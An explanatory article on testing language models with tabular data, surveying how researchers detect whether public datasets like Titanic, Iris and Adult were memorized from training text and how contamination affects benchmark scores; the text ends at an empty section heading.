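# Reasoning and recall in language models' performance on tabular data

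## How language models are tested on tables, and what contamination means

Tabular data are records arranged in a grid, with one row per patient, passenger or house and one column per attribute. Predicting one column from the others is a standard machine learning task, and specialized algorithms, especially large collections of decision trees, do it well. Language models, the neural networks behind chatbots, are instead trained to continue text, using a collection that includes much of the public web. Since 2022, researchers have given them tables written out as text and asked them for a missing label or value. The models often answer well after seeing only a few labeled rows, and sometimes after seeing none.

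Such a score can be hard to interpret because many of the tables are well-known public files that were probably in the training text, answers included. Contamination means that the test data, or close copies of them, were in the model's training data. A model may score well on a contaminated test by recalling the answers, and could then do worse on a table that was not in its training data.

### From a row to a prompt

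A language model takes in text, so a table must first be written out as text, a step called serialization. For example, the Titanic dataset, a practice problem on the machine-learning competition site Kaggle, is a list of passengers. Its second row describes Mrs. John Bradley Cumings, who was 38, traveled first class and survived. *Can Foundation Models Wrangle Your Data?* (Narayan, Chami and colleagues, 2022) joined column names and values with colons, which for her would give "Sex: female Age: 38". *TabLLM* (Hegselmann, Buendia and colleagues, 2022) got its best results from short sentences ("The sex is female. The age is 38."). *LIFT* (Dinh, Zeng and colleagues, 2022) put the whole row into one sentence, or replaced the column names with x1, x2 and so on.

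The choice of format matters most when the model has few or no labeled examples. Hegselmann and colleagues tested nine formats, eight of them on nine public datasets. With no labeled examples, sentences did better than a bare list of names and values, but the advantage was gone after eight examples. With few examples, accuracy fell when they left out the column names or attached them to the wrong columns, and it fell further when they scrambled the values. Column names therefore give a language model information that a decision tree can't use. With a few hundred examples, the formats performed almost equally well. Having another language model rewrite the rows as fluent prose mostly made results worse. GPT-3, for instance, added the remark "this car is a good choice" to a row about a car.

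The serialized rows then go into a prompt. Bordt, Nori and colleagues (2024), in *Elephants Never Forget*, wrote each row as a condition, put a description of the task in front and included 20 labeled rows. Here is a prompt on that pattern, cut down to three labeled rows from the top of the Titanic file ("Pclass" is the ticket class, and 1 means that the passenger survived):

```
You help to predict who survived the sinking of the Titanic.

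IF Name = Braund, Mr. Owen Harris, Pclass = 3, Sex = male, Age = 22 THEN Survived = 0
IF Name = Heikkinen, Miss. Laina, Pclass = 3, Sex = female, Age = 26 THEN Survived = 1
IF Name = Futrelle, Mrs. Jacques Heath, Pclass = 1, Sex = female, Age = 35 THEN Survived = 1
IF Name = Cumings, Mrs. John Bradley, Pclass = 1, Sex = female, Age = 38 THEN Survived =
```

The model continues the text, and the tester reads off the next digit. This is few-shot prompting, in which a few solved examples precede the question. A zero-shot prompt contains the task description and the question but no examples. Neither method changes the model's weights, whereas fine-tuning changes them by further training on labeled rows. Papers use these terms inconsistently. Hegselmann and colleagues use "few-shot" to mean fine-tuning on a few rows. Some later papers also broaden the term "serialization". *Summarize-Exemplify-Reflect*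 (2025) uses it to include the task background, the labeled examples and rules mined from the data.

Scores can vary considerably with the wording of a prompt and the examples in it. Narayan and colleagues tested whether a model could tell if two product listings matched. Changing "the same" to "equivalent" in the question shifted F1 scores (out of 100) by an average of 9.4 points across three datasets, and examples picked by hand beat random ones by 14.7 points. These figures are rough because the tests used at most 200 cases per dataset. Even so, a drop of a few points after someone reformats a table is not by itself evidence that the model had memorized it.

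### Three kinds of task

In classification, the model picks a label from a fixed set, as in the prompt above. In imputation, it fills in a value missing from a row, such as Mrs. Cumings's age or the zip code for an address, and the possible answers need not be known in advance. For questions about counterfactual tables, the tester replaces real facts with valid but false ones, for example by moving Mrs. Cumings to third class, and asks a question that can be answered from the altered table. The model will answer "third" if it relies on the table and "first" if it falls back on memory.

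### Three routes to a right answer

Suppose the model correctly completes the prompt with a 1. It may have seen this row during training and memorized that this passenger survived. The name makes such recall easy. YData's *titanic report*, a sample page for a data-profiling tool, shows 891 distinct names in 891 rows, so each name identifies exactly one row.

The model may instead have learned, without storing the row, that women and first-class passengers survived more often than others. This is world knowledge, meaning general facts about a domain that a model can learn without seeing the test dataset. Here, it is enough to predict many of the outcomes correctly. Kaggle's sample answer file for the competition uses only sex, predicting that every woman lives and every man dies.

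The model could also use the labeled rows. In the prompt, both women lived and the man died, and a learner that knew nothing about ships could extend that pattern to the fourth row just as well if the columns were named X1 and X2. In-context learning means inferring a pattern from labeled examples in the prompt, with no change to the model's weights.

Only recall depends on contamination. A test set stands in for cases whose answers are not yet known. Remembering whether Mrs. Cumings survived the Titanic does not help with any other passenger, so a score based on such memories does not predict performance on new data. World knowledge does apply to new cases, and a model can fairly use the link between high glucose and diabetes, just as a doctor would with a new patient.

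But a model that answers from world knowledge has not learned anything from the table, and it would give the same answer without the three labeled rows. A good score therefore doesn't show that the model would do well on tables whose columns mean little in ordinary language, where world knowledge is little help. Hegselmann and colleagues give the example of columns that stand for genes.

They report AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5. On Adult, a census table used to predict high incomes, their model scored 0.84 with no labeled rows and the same after fine-tuning on 64. To see what drove the predictions, they fitted a logistic regression (a weighted sum of the columns) to the model's answers. Capital gains and advanced degrees got large positive weights, and farming and unpaid work got large negative ones, much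 as in a regression fitted to the true labels. They attribute this to prior knowledge, which is plausible, but Adult is public, and a model that had seen the file in training could produce similar weights. Their private data are better evidence of prior knowledge. On de-identified claims from a US health insurer, which are unlikely to have been in any training text, the model scored between 0.67 and 0.71 with no labeled rows.

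A single correct answer cannot show whether the model used recall, world knowledge or the pattern in the prompt. A first-class woman who died would be a more informative test, since recall gives 0 (died) for her while world knowledge and the pattern both give 1 (survived). Testers need many such rows, or a change to the data that prevents the model from using one of the three methods.

It is also not always clear where memorized rows end and general knowledge begins. A model can have partial knowledge of a dataset, which is information about that specific file that helps it answer even if it cannot reproduce rows. It might know that 491 of the 891 passengers in the file traveled third class. That is neither a memory of one passenger nor a general fact about shipwrecks, but it also comes from exposure to the test data. Titanic is an especially difficult case because some online writing about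 who survived is commentary on this file.

### Reciting a table and gaining from it

Verbatim memorization is narrower than contamination and means that the model can reproduce rows or cells exactly. Bordt and colleagues treat it as the extreme case of contamination, in which a dataset occurs so often in the training text that the model can consistently generate it. Recitation is not a reliable test for whether a score is inflated, because either can occur without the other.

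The clearest demonstration that memorizing test answers and benefiting from them must be measured separately comes from text, not tables. In *Data Contamination*, Magar and Schwartz (2022) trained BERT, a small language model, on Wikipedia mixed with many copies of a sentiment dataset, labels included, but left out half of the test sentences. They measured memorization right after this training, as how much more accurately the model filled in labels for sentences it had seen than for sentences it had not. Exploitation was the same difference after they fine-tuned the model for the task. In one run, memorization was 15 percentage points and exploitation was less than one, so the model had stored labels but made almost no use of them. When the copies came in the first third of training, exploitation rose as high as 17 points and exceeded the measured memorization. BERT is tiny by current standards,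 and Magar and Schwartz warn that some of their results may not hold for larger models.

GPT-4 can recite parts of the Pima Diabetes dataset, but with no visible gain in predicting diabetes. One column in the dataset holds a score for family history, given to three decimals. When Bordt and colleagues showed GPT-4 the rest of a row and asked for this score, it gave the exact value in 243 of 250 cases. Its accuracy at predicting diabetes was only 0.74, while logistic regression reached 0.78. If GPT-4 had been looking up the diagnoses, its accuracy should have been close to 1. When the researchers changed digits throughout the table so that rows no longer matched the file, its accuracy was 0.73, a difference well within the standard error of 0.02.

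Results on the Adult dataset point the other way. In *When Large Language Models Know the Table*, Silvestri, Veglianti and colleagues (2025) asked six models to continue the file from various points, and none produced a correct row in 250 attempts. Five of the six still beat chance on multiple-choice questions about the contents of the rows, which Silvestri and colleagues count as contamination. They did not measure whether this knowledge raises scores on the ordinary prediction task. They consider contamination a problem even if it doesn't, because interpreting a benchmark result requires assuming that the examples were new to the model. That seems right as a rule for reporting results, but judging how good a model actually is also requires knowing how much contamination inflates its score, which neither recitation nor multiple-choice tests measure.

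### The standard datasets and their many copies

A few tables come up again and again in this research.

| Dataset | Rows | Each row describes | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iris | 150 | a flower, by four measurements of petals and sepals | species, one of three |
| Wine | 178 | a wine, by 13 measurements | type of wine, one of three |
| Pima Diabetes | 768 | a woman of Pima heritage, by eight clinical variables | diabetes or not |
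| Titanic | 891 | a passenger | survived or died |
| California Housing | 20,640 | a district of California | median house value, often simplified to above or below the midpoint |
| Adult (also "Income") | 48,842 | a person in the 1994 US census | income above $50,000 or not |

Accuracy on these tables has to be compared with a baseline because some labels are much more common than others. In Adult, 11,687 people earn more than $50,000, so a program that always predicts $50,000 or less is right 76% of the time. This 76% is the majority-class baseline. Lift is accuracy minus the baseline, in percentage points. In Pima Diabetes, 268 of the 768 women have the disease, so the baseline is 65%, and GPT-4's lift is about 9 points.

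Famous tables are more exposed to contamination than most test material. Each usually circulates as one fixed CSV file, a plain text file with commas between the values, so every copy repeats the same characters in the same order. The smallest are only a few pages long, and people copy them constantly. Akheel added the Titanic file to a tutorial repository of Data Science Dojo, a training company, with Mrs. Cumings just below the header. YData prints her name on its sample page. Many beginners' exercises also show her entry when they load the file and display the first few rows in a notebook.

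Repetition of this kind makes a model retain things. When Magar and Schwartz raised the number of copies in BERT's training text to 200, memorization reached 60 points and exploitation almost 40. The habit of displaying the top of a file may also explain why Bordt and colleagues found that GPT-4 could generate all of Iris but only the opening rows of Adult and California Housing.

### How prompting with tables began

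The practice took shape within a few months of 2022, mostly on public data. In May Narayan and colleagues gave GPT-3 five data-cleaning and integration tasks, with at most ten examples in the prompt, and it beat systems built for the purpose on many standard benchmarks. They described the model as having "no prior exposure" to "the syntax of tabular data", a doubtful assumption for a model trained on web text. In June Dinh and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 and the open model GPT-J on tables from OpenML, a public repository. GPT-J reached 97% on Iris, against 28% for a copy that started from random weights. Pretraining clearly helped, but the comparison doesn't show whether it helped by teaching the model language or by exposing it to Iris. Hegselmann and colleagues followed in October with tests on the nine public datasets and the private insurance claims. Bordt and colleagues later cited all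 three studies as part of a literature that often neglected contamination. Checks have since become more common. *Do You Even Need More Data?* (2026), which ranks five serializations on 32 datasets, includes a memorization check for the eight that contain free text.

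## Testing whether a model can reproduce a dataset word for word

The most direct way to test whether a table was in a model's training data is to see whether the model can reproduce it word for word. Bordt and colleagues designed four tests for this and released them as an open-source Python package, tabmemcheck. The tests use only the model's replies, so they also work on commercial models whose training data are secret. They rely on each table having one standard CSV file.

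### The four tests

In each test, the model sees part of the file and must supply a missing part, character for character. To make a chat model continue a table rather than comment on it, Bordt and colleagues instruct it to act as an autocomplete tool and add a few solved examples. They take these from other datasets because examples from the tested one would reveal some of its contents.

The header test covers the top of the file. The model sees the column names and the first rows, and the text breaks off in the middle of a row. For the Titanic file, the prompt could end like this, partway through the second row (the three numbers are the passenger's number, the outcome and the ticket class):

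```
2,1,1,"Cumings, Mrs. Jo
```

A model that has memorized this part of the file will finish Mrs. Cumings's name, give her age, ticket number (PC 17599) and fare (71.2833), and go on to the next passengers. The tester makes four attempts, cutting the text off partway through row 2, 4, 6 or 8, and counts the best one. To pass, the model must complete at least the next row. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 completed either many rows or none.

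The row completion test covers the rest of the file. The prompt contains several consecutive rows from a random position, and the model must produce the row that follows. This requires recall of both the row's contents and its place in the order.

The feature completion test doesn't depend on the order of the rows. The tester picks a random row, hides one cell and shows the model the rest of the row. The hidden cell should come from a column in which almost every value is different, such as passengers' names or a measurement with many decimals. For Mrs. Cumings, the model would see her age, class, ticket and fare and have to give her name.

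The first token test uses the same prompts as row completion but scores only the first token of the answer. A token is the chunk of text a model produces in one step, and here it is usually the first digits of the next row. In Adult, the first column is age, so a model could often be right by luck. Its score must therefore beat the best guess possible without memory. If the rows are in random order, the best guess is the most common first token. Otherwise, the tester trains a classifier to predict the token from the preceding rows and uses its accuracy as the baseline. The test can't be used on Titanic, where the first column numbers the passengers.

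### Why exact copies are strong evidence

A model can learn from other sources that first-class tickets were expensive, but not that Mrs. Cumings paid exactly 71.2833. Much of a table is random in the sense that even someone who knew everything about the population the data came from couldn't say which values ended up in which row. If a model without access to the web or the file consistently reproduces such values, they must have been in its training data.

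A short calculation shows how little room there is for luck. Suppose that no value fills more than 1% of a column and that the other cells in a row give no clue to the hidden one. Any guess then has at most a 1% chance of being right. In 25 attempts, there are 3,268,760 ways to choose which 10 are correct, so the probability of exactly 10 correct guesses is at most

3,268,760 × 0.01¹⁰ × 0.99¹⁵ ≈ 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁴

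Including the chance of 11 or more correct guesses barely raises the probability, which stays below one in 10¹³. A tester therefore doesn't need a high score or a large sample. Ten correct cells out of 25 would rule out guessing, even if the other 15 were wrong.

The argument is weaker when the values are easier to predict than the calculation assumes. This can happen in several ways.

In some files, the order of the rows makes the next row predictable. In California Housing, neighboring rows tend to describe neighboring districts, and the first column is longitude. Given the previous rows, a simple classifier correctly predicts the first token of the next row 95% of the time, so Bordt and colleagues left this dataset out of the first token test. Their package includes a check for such patterns, which tests whether a column can be predicted from the rows above. This should be impossible if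 the rows are independent.

Duplicate rows are another problem. FICO, a table of credit records, contains many identical rows filled with -9. In one run of 25 attempts, the only FICO row GPT-4 completed correctly was one of these.

Coarse measurements also make a model more likely to reproduce rows by chance. The Iris dataset records petal and sepal measurements to one decimal place, and many of its flowers are nearly identical, so a model that had never seen the file could get a few rows right. No column is varied enough for the feature completion test.

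For these reasons, Bordt and colleagues judged each result by hand on the tests that count correct answers. They considered the number of correct answers in light of how predictable the data were, and set no pass mark.

### GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eleven datasets

Their main results, from 2024, cover six famous datasets and five that the models were unlikely to have seen. One of the five, Spaceship Titanic, is an invented dataset that Kaggle released in 2022. Another, FICO, is available only after registration. The researchers assembled the other three, two from the 2022 American Community Survey (ACS) and one from hospital records (ICU). The two models had the same header results on every dataset.

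| Dataset | Header test | Rows completed, GPT-3.5 | Rows completed, GPT-4 | Cells completed, GPT-3.5 | Cells completed, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Titanic | passed | 194 of 250 | 222 of 250 | 238 of 250 | 236 of 250 |
| Iris | passed | 35 of 136 | 125 of 136 | no suitable column | no suitable column |
| Wine | passed | 16 of 164 | 84 of 164 | 77 of 178 | 131 of 178 |
| Pima Diabetes | passed | 18 of 250 | 79 of 250 | 237 of 250 | 243 of 250 |
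| Adult | passed | 0 of 250 | 0 of 250 | 0 of 250 | 0 of 250 |
| California Housing | passed | 0 of 250 | 0 of 250 | 0 of 250 | 1 of 250 |
| FICO | failed | 1 of 250 | 2 of 250 | 2 of 250 | 14 of 250 |
| Spaceship Titanic | failed | 0 of 250 | 0 of 250 | 0 of 250 | 2 of 250 |
| ICU | failed | 0 of 25 | 0 of 25 | 0 of 25 | 0 of 25 |
| ACS Income | failed | 0 of 25 | 0 of 25 | 2 of 25 | 2 of 25 |
| ACS Travel | failed | 0 of 25 | 0 of 25 | 2 of 25 | 0 of 25 |

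The models could reproduce the first rows of all six famous datasets verbatim. On Titanic, Iris, Wine and Pima Diabetes, they could also reproduce rows or cells from random places in the file. Bordt and colleagues conclude that the models had essentially memorized these four files in full.

The Pima Diabetes results show that a model's recall can depend heavily on the cue. GPT-3.5 gave the hidden cell in 237 of 250 cases but completed only 18 rows. Row completion is harder because one wrong digit makes the whole answer wrong and because the model must recall which patient comes next. If the researchers had run only that test, they might have missed how well GPT-3.5 had memorized the file.

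The few correct answers on the unfamiliar datasets are not evidence of memorization. For the two ACS tables, the hidden cell was a person's occupation, which many people share. GPT-4's 14 correct cells on FICO look more suspicious, but they amount to 5.6% of its attempts, the same as the percentage of duplicate rows in FICO. GPT-4 may have filled in -9 where the rest of the row was -9.

On Adult and California Housing, the models could recite only the opening rows. The first token test confirms this for Adult, whose rows are in random order. GPT-4 was right 27% of the time, against 26% for always naming the most common token. In an earlier workshop paper, Bordt and colleagues found the same pattern on a diabetes dataset that comes with the software library scikit-learn.

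Even if a model knew the first 25 rows of Adult perfectly, a random test sample of 1,000 rows would contain fewer than one of them on average. Recalling memorized rows could therefore hardly raise a score on Adult, though it could raise a score on Titanic a great deal.

### Open models

Bordt and colleagues also ran the header and row completion tests on five open models, using seven of the datasets. The models were OLMo 7B, Gemma 2 27B, Llama 3 70B, Qwen1.5 72B and Llama 3.1 405B. The last number in each name is the model's size in billions of parameters, the values a model learns in training. All except OLMo could reproduce the first rows of Titanic, Adult, Pima Diabetes and Iris. All five could complete random rows of Iris, but the only other clear success with random rows was Gemma's on Titanic. None showed clear signs of having memorized Spaceship Titanic or FICO.

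Silvestri and colleagues later repeated all four tests on six open models, most of them smaller, and found much less. On Adult, no model produced a single correct row or cell in 250 attempts. On Titanic, the best results were 12 rows and 13 cells out of 250. Only Iris produced high scores, and these varied enormously:

| Model | Iris rows completed, of 250 |
|---|---|
| Qwen-32B | 182 |
| Qwen-7B | 109 |
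| Mistral-7B | 52 |
| GPT-OSS | 48 |
| Llama-8B | 5 |
| Qwen-14B | 1 |

Qwen-32B has clearly memorized much of Iris. Llama-8B's five rows could be luck, given how similar the flowers are. Qwen-14B's result is the strangest, since a smaller and a larger model from the same family both did far better. It probably also memorized at least some rows but handled the prompt differently, for example by answering in another format.

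Some of the other results may reflect technical problems. All six models scored 0 out of 250 on the first token test for every dataset. Qwen-32B can't have produced 182 correct rows of Iris without getting many first tokens right, so that test was probably scored incorrectly. Qwen-32B also got only 3 of 17 rows right on the header test for Iris, even though people copy the top of the file more often than the rest. The 250 attempts on Iris must include repeats, because the file has only 150 rows.

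Silvestri and colleagues argue instead that reciting rows is too coarse a measure of contamination, and that the tests give no rule for deciding when a score like Llama-8B's counts as evidence of it. Both criticisms are fair. The researchers' own multiple-choice questions pointed to contamination on Adult and Titanic, where the recitation tests had found almost none.

### What a negative result means

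Bordt and colleagues describe their tests as highly significant, meaning that they rarely raise a false alarm. When a model reproduces random values, the tester can therefore be confident that those values were in its training data. The tests' power, meaning how reliably they detect memorization, is unknown because a model may have memorized a table that a given prompt fails to draw out.

When asked in an ordinary chat for the column names of the FICO dataset, GPT-4 replied that it didn't know them because it had never seen the dataset. But when Bordt and colleagues gave it solved examples from other datasets before asking, it listed the names.

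The row completion test alone would not have shown that GPT-4 could reproduce part of the California Housing file. GPT-4 failed to complete any of 250 random rows, but when Bordt and colleagues gave it only the dataset's name and columns and asked for sample rows, 10.4% of its answers were exact copies of rows in the file. Some or all of these copies may have come from the opening rows, which GPT-4 was already known to recite.

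Test results also depend on the model and prompt. PyPI's *Testing Language Models for Memorization of Tabular Data*, the download page for tabmemcheck, says the chat prompts were designed for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. For other models, it recommends testing the base version, which has been trained only to continue text. In its example, Llama-2-70B continued the Iris dataset from the fifth row without a mistake. A poor result from another company's chat model may therefore reflect the prompt more than the model's memory.

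Small samples add further uncertainty. If a prompt could extract 11% of a table's rows, 25 attempts would still all fail about one time in 20. If it could extract only about 1.2%, 250 attempts would all fail about as often. A score of 0 out of 250 is therefore good evidence that this prompt can extract very little of the table from this model. It does not show how much another prompt might extract, or how much the model has learned from the table but cannot reproduce.

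Passing the header test does not show whether a model has memorized the rows further down. GPT-4's ordinary accuracy on Pima Diabetes also suggests that even a model that can recite a whole file may not use that knowledge when it predicts labels.

### Replacing judgment with a rule

Judging results by hand becomes impractical with many models and datasets, so Ronval, Dupont and Nijssen (2025) automated it in *Detection of Large Language Model Contamination with Tabular Data*. In some of their nine tests, the model has to give general information about a dataset, such as its name, its columns or the values a column can take. In others, it has to supply missing cells or whole rows.

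Under their rule for the general questions, a reply counts as a hint of contamination if it contains any word from the correct answer that is not in an English dictionary. Adult, for example, has a column called "fnlwgt", which a model is unlikely to produce by accident. If the correct answer consists entirely of dictionary words, such as "age" and "education", the reply must contain all of them. For missing cells and rows, the reply must contain every missing value exactly.

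They applied the rule to 15 models and nine datasets. One dataset, on the recurrence of thyroid cancer, was released after all the models were trained, and the rule correctly found no hints of contamination. Commercial models had the highest contamination scores, between 0.53 and 0.60 on a scale from 0 to 1. GPT-J scored 0.17 and T0 scored 0.01. Hegselmann and colleagues used T0 for TabLLM, so T0's low score gives some support to their view that its predictions came from prior knowledge of the world and not from the test files.

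Ronval and colleagues conclude that larger and more closed models are more contaminated. Their data can't separate the effect of size from that of being closed, because hardware limits led them to test the smallest version of each open model. The scores also depend on how readily a model answers. Gemini 1.5 scored slightly lower than Gemini 1.0 and often replied that it lacked the information to respond. The researchers attribute this to added filters. Gemma 2 lost points because it wrote code when asked to identify a dataset.

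The rule makes results reproducible, but it ignores how predictable the answer is, so it will sometimes count a good guess as memorization. As Ronval and colleagues note, the income column in Adult has only two possible values, so a model can easily guess it. The calculation for random values doesn't apply to such a column. Ronval and colleagues worry more about missing real memorization, because a researcher who trusts a negative result may then report an inflated score.

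### Using the tests to choose benchmarks

Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Limited Reference, Reliable Generation*, studied how well language models can generate realistic rows when only a few real ones are available. They used tabmemcheck to sort their test datasets by whether the models could already recall them. They ran the header test and a simpler test in which the model lists a dataset's column names.

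Jiang and colleagues found signs of memorization in two of the datasets they went on to use, Adult and a table of heart patients. In the header test, GPT-3.5, which generated the rows in their main experiments, got every row right on Adult and 22% right on the heart data. All the models they tested scored zero on four other datasets, which they labeled "unseen".

That label is stronger than the tests can support. Qwen2.5-32B scored zero on the column names of Adult, yet it correctly identified the dataset and described its uses. The researchers noticed this by reading the model's reply, since the score didn't reflect it. "Not recited" would be a more accurate label for the four datasets.

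Sorting the data was still useful. From 30 real rows of Adult, an existing row-generation method, CLLM, produced data that trained a classifier to an F1 score of 73, compared with 77 for a classifier trained on the original data. On one of the "unseen" datasets, about a disease, the scores were 62 and 94. Jiang and colleagues see contamination as a likely reason for such gaps. But the datasets also differ in difficulty, and 30 rows may represent one dataset better than another.

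### Checks in recent studies

*CoRTeC* (Nnona, 2026) presents a method for releasing synthetic versions of private tables, in which a language model can write the rows. Nnona notes that a model trained on public text may already have learned a public benchmark, and the accompanying software includes a memorization test. In experiments on Adult and two other datasets, none of the synthetic rows copied a row of the training data. This doesn't show that the models couldn't reproduce these tables word for word, because they were prompted to write new rows that matched given counts.

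A model can also show knowledge of a table without reciting any of it. *Why Large Language Models Fail at Tabular Prediction* (2026) describes a test in which the prompt contains labeled rows from every class except one, and the model must classify rows from the missing class. A method that learns only from the prompt should score about zero, because it never sees the right label. The language model almost always gave the original label on Iris and a breast cancer dataset.

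## Detecting partial knowledge of a dataset

GPT-3.5 failed to complete a single random row or cell of California Housing, but it can write new rows with overall statistics similar to those of the real ones. This partial knowledge is harder to establish than recitation, because a model can get some of the same results from general knowledge about houses, passengers or flowers.

### Writing new rows from memory

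Bordt and colleagues tested whether GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had learned how the columns of a table relate to one another. In one test, they showed the model the first few values of a row and asked it to continue. They counted the model's next value as valid if some row in the file began with the same values followed by that one. For comparison, they drew values at random in proportion to how often each occurs in the column (the column's marginal distribution).

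On eight columns of Adult, both models did at least as well as the random draws, and on some they did significantly better. One of these was the column that encodes a person's education as a number, such as 13 for a bachelor's degree. On the FICO credit table, the models did well on some columns and significantly worse than the random draws on others.

A valid completion has several possible explanations. The model may have memorized the rows, learned the relations between columns from this file, or learned them from similar tables, or it may just be good at guessing. Bordt and colleagues think the last two are unlikely to produce good completions for every column, since most tables have a few columns that are unlike any found elsewhere. The education code is one example, because general knowledge about schooling would hardly lead a model to 13.

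In a second test, the model had to write whole rows given only the dataset's name and columns, with sample rows from other datasets as a guide. The researchers collected 1,000 rows per dataset and calculated the correlation between each pair of columns, a number from -1 to 1 that measures how closely two columns rise and fall together. They compared these correlations with those in the real file, mostly by eye.

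The correlations matched remarkably well on Titanic and California Housing, and Bordt and colleagues also count Adult, Pima Diabetes and Iris as successes. On FICO, the models reproduced the column names and the format of the values but got the correlations wrong, so a model can learn a table's layout without learning its contents. The result for Wine was ambiguous, even though GPT-4 could fill in most of its hidden cells. The correlation test can therefore miss a dataset that a recitation test detects.

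For California Housing, only 0.1% of the rows GPT-3.5 generated were copies of real ones. On average, a generated row shared 3.1 of its 10 values with the closest real row, about as many as real rows share with each other (3.07). Yet 99.5% of the individual values occur somewhere in the file, although one column, median income, has four decimal places. Even if every value missing from the file were an income, about 95% of the generated incomes would still match the file exactly. A model that made up plausible incomes would produce values that aren't in the file much more often.

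GPT-3.5 therefore seems to have stored many exact values without storing which district they belong to. Some of these values may come from the opening rows, which it can recite. The correlations are weaker evidence of exposure to the file, because a model can learn from other text roughly where California lies and that districts with more households have more rooms. A new table on an equally familiar subject would help show how much of this a model can infer from general knowledge. Bordt and colleagues could not run the test on their 2022 census tables, because the models could not supply the columns or suitable values for them.

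### Multiple-choice probes

Choosing an answer is easier than producing one, so multiple-choice questions may reveal knowledge that a model can't express by writing rows. *Evaluating Latent Knowledge of Public Tabular Datasets in Large Language Models* (Silvestri et al., 2025) introduced a set of such questions, and its later version, *When Large Language Models Know the Table*, extended the set. Each question, or probe, tests what the model already knows about a dataset. Every probe has five options, so random guessing gives 20% accuracy on average.

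A completion probe hides part of a row. Here is an invented one for Mrs. Cumings of the Titanic:

```
Complete the masked column in this row.

Survived = 1, Pclass = 1, Sex = female, Age = 38, SibSp = 1, Parch = 0, Fare = ?, Embarked = C

1. Fare = 8.05
2. Fare = 71.2833
3. Fare = 13
4. Fare = 26.55
5. Fare = 7.25
```

A model that has memorized the row will choose option 2. A model that has learned only that first-class tickets were expensive can rule out options 1, 3 and 5, and then has a 50% chance of choosing option 2.

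In an existence probe, the model is given five complete rows and must pick the one that is in the dataset. The other four are copies of that row with some cells changed. In Silvestri and colleagues' Adult example, all five rows describe an 81-year-old widow with a bachelor's degree, but only one has the education code 13. A model that has learned how Adult encodes education can pick the right row without having memorized it.

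Both kinds of probe hide or change about a fifth of the columns, but never the label. For Adult, that is three of 14 columns. The program favors columns whose values vary a lot, since a column with one dominant value would make the question too easy.

The program also favors unusual rows. To score a row, it picks a few columns at random, finds for each column the share *f* of the table's rows that have the same value, and adds up log(1/*f*). It repeats this with other columns and averages the results. In the Titanic file, 216 of the 891 passengers traveled first class and 314 were women. On those two columns, a first-class woman scores ln(891/216) + ln(891/314) ≈ 2.5, while a third-class man scores about 1.0. The program ranks the rows by this score and takes its probes from the top. This is meant to make a model less likely to get a row right by assuming that everything about it is typical.

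### Four versions of each table

To find out what a model relied on when it did well on these probes, Silvestri and colleagues asked the same questions about four versions of each table.

| Version | How it differs from the original |
|---|---|
| Real | no changes |
| Like | each cell is a random draw from its column, regardless of the rest of the row |
| Swapped | every category stands in for a different one, and each numeric column runs in reverse |
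| Obfuscated | codes such as "f1" and "c0" replace the column names and categories, but the numbers stay the same |

The like version keeps the marginal distribution of each column and destroys the relations between columns. The swapped version does keep those relations, but they now connect the wrong values. If "Private" becomes "Federal-gov" in one row of Adult, it does so in every row. For a number *x* in a column that runs from *N*min to *N*max, the replacement is

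*N*max − *x* + *N*min

Ages in Adult run from 17 to 90, so a person aged 38 becomes 69. (This is the formula in the appendix. The one in the main text is a misprint that can produce values outside the column's range.)

The program uses the same row positions and hides the same columns in every version, which makes the scores easier to compare. However, the prompt includes the dataset's name for the first three versions, but only the phrase "a tabular dataset" for the obfuscated version. If the score drops there, the reason could be the missing column names, categories or dataset name.

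### Baselines and the statistical test

Silvestri and colleagues compare each model with three simple opponents. The first guesses at random. The other two know how common each value is in the real table, but nothing about how columns relate. They score an option by adding up the logarithms of the frequencies of its values:

*S*(option) = Σ log *p*(value)

For a category, *p* is roughly its share of the column, and for a number, it is the share of rows in the same range. One opponent always picks the option with the highest score. The other picks at random, in proportion to the product of the frequencies, so it is more likely to pick common values.

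To decide whether the model is really better than an opponent, they use McNemar's test, which looks only at the probes where exactly one of the two is right. Suppose that there are 200 completion probes. The model gets 75 right and the random guesser gets 40, of which 15 are the same. The model alone is then right on 60 probes and the guesser alone on 25. If they were equally good, each of these 85 probes would be as likely to go one way as the other. The probability that the model would win at least 60 of them is

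Σ C(85, *k*) / 2⁸⁵ for *k* = 60 to 85, or about 0.0001

The researchers require a result below 0.01. If a model beats the random guesser by this standard on the real version, they conclude the model is contaminated with the dataset. The two opponents that use frequencies help with interpretation but don't affect this conclusion.

McNemar's test compares two sets of answers to the same probes, so the result depends partly on how well the random guesser happens to do. Llama-8B scored 0.35 on completion for both Iris and a table of credit card clients, but it counts as contaminated only on the credit card table. Against a fixed chance rate of 20%, 70 right answers out of 200 would be more than five standard deviations above chance. Comparing the model's score directly with that rate would be a more powerful test.

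### The registry

The results form a registry of 54 model-dataset pairs, 21 of which show a signal. The six models are Mistral-7B, Qwen-7B, Qwen-14B, Qwen-32B, Llama-8B and Llama-70B. For each dataset, the table gives the number of models with a signal and then the completion scores of Llama-70B, the largest model.

| Dataset | Models with a signal | Real | Like | Swapped | Obfuscated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
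| Adult | 6 | 0.72 | 0.57 | 0.23 | 0.19 |
| Titanic | 6 | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.12 | 0.28 |
| Credit (card clients who default) | 5 | 0.39 | 0.23 | 0.32 | 0.68 |
| Iris | 4 | 0.53 | 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| Pima Diabetes | 0 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.42 |
| Blood (donors who return) | 0 | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.31 |
| Gamma (telescope readings) | 0 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.22 | 0.23 |
| Mushroom (edible or poisonous) | 0 | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
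| Synthetic control | 0 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.13 |

The synthetic control is a table of 50,000 rows that the researchers generated, so no model can have been trained on it. A signal on this table would have indicated a fault in the method.

Completion probes were more sensitive than existence probes. On Titanic, every model beat random guessing at completion, but only the larger ones beat it at recognizing the real row. Larger models generally scored higher, with completion on Adult rising from 0.44 for Mistral-7B to 0.72 for Llama-70B. Silvestri and colleagues take this to mean that larger models are better at using earlier exposure to a dataset. But larger models also have more general knowledge, which alone could raise their scores.

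### Why beating random choice is not enough

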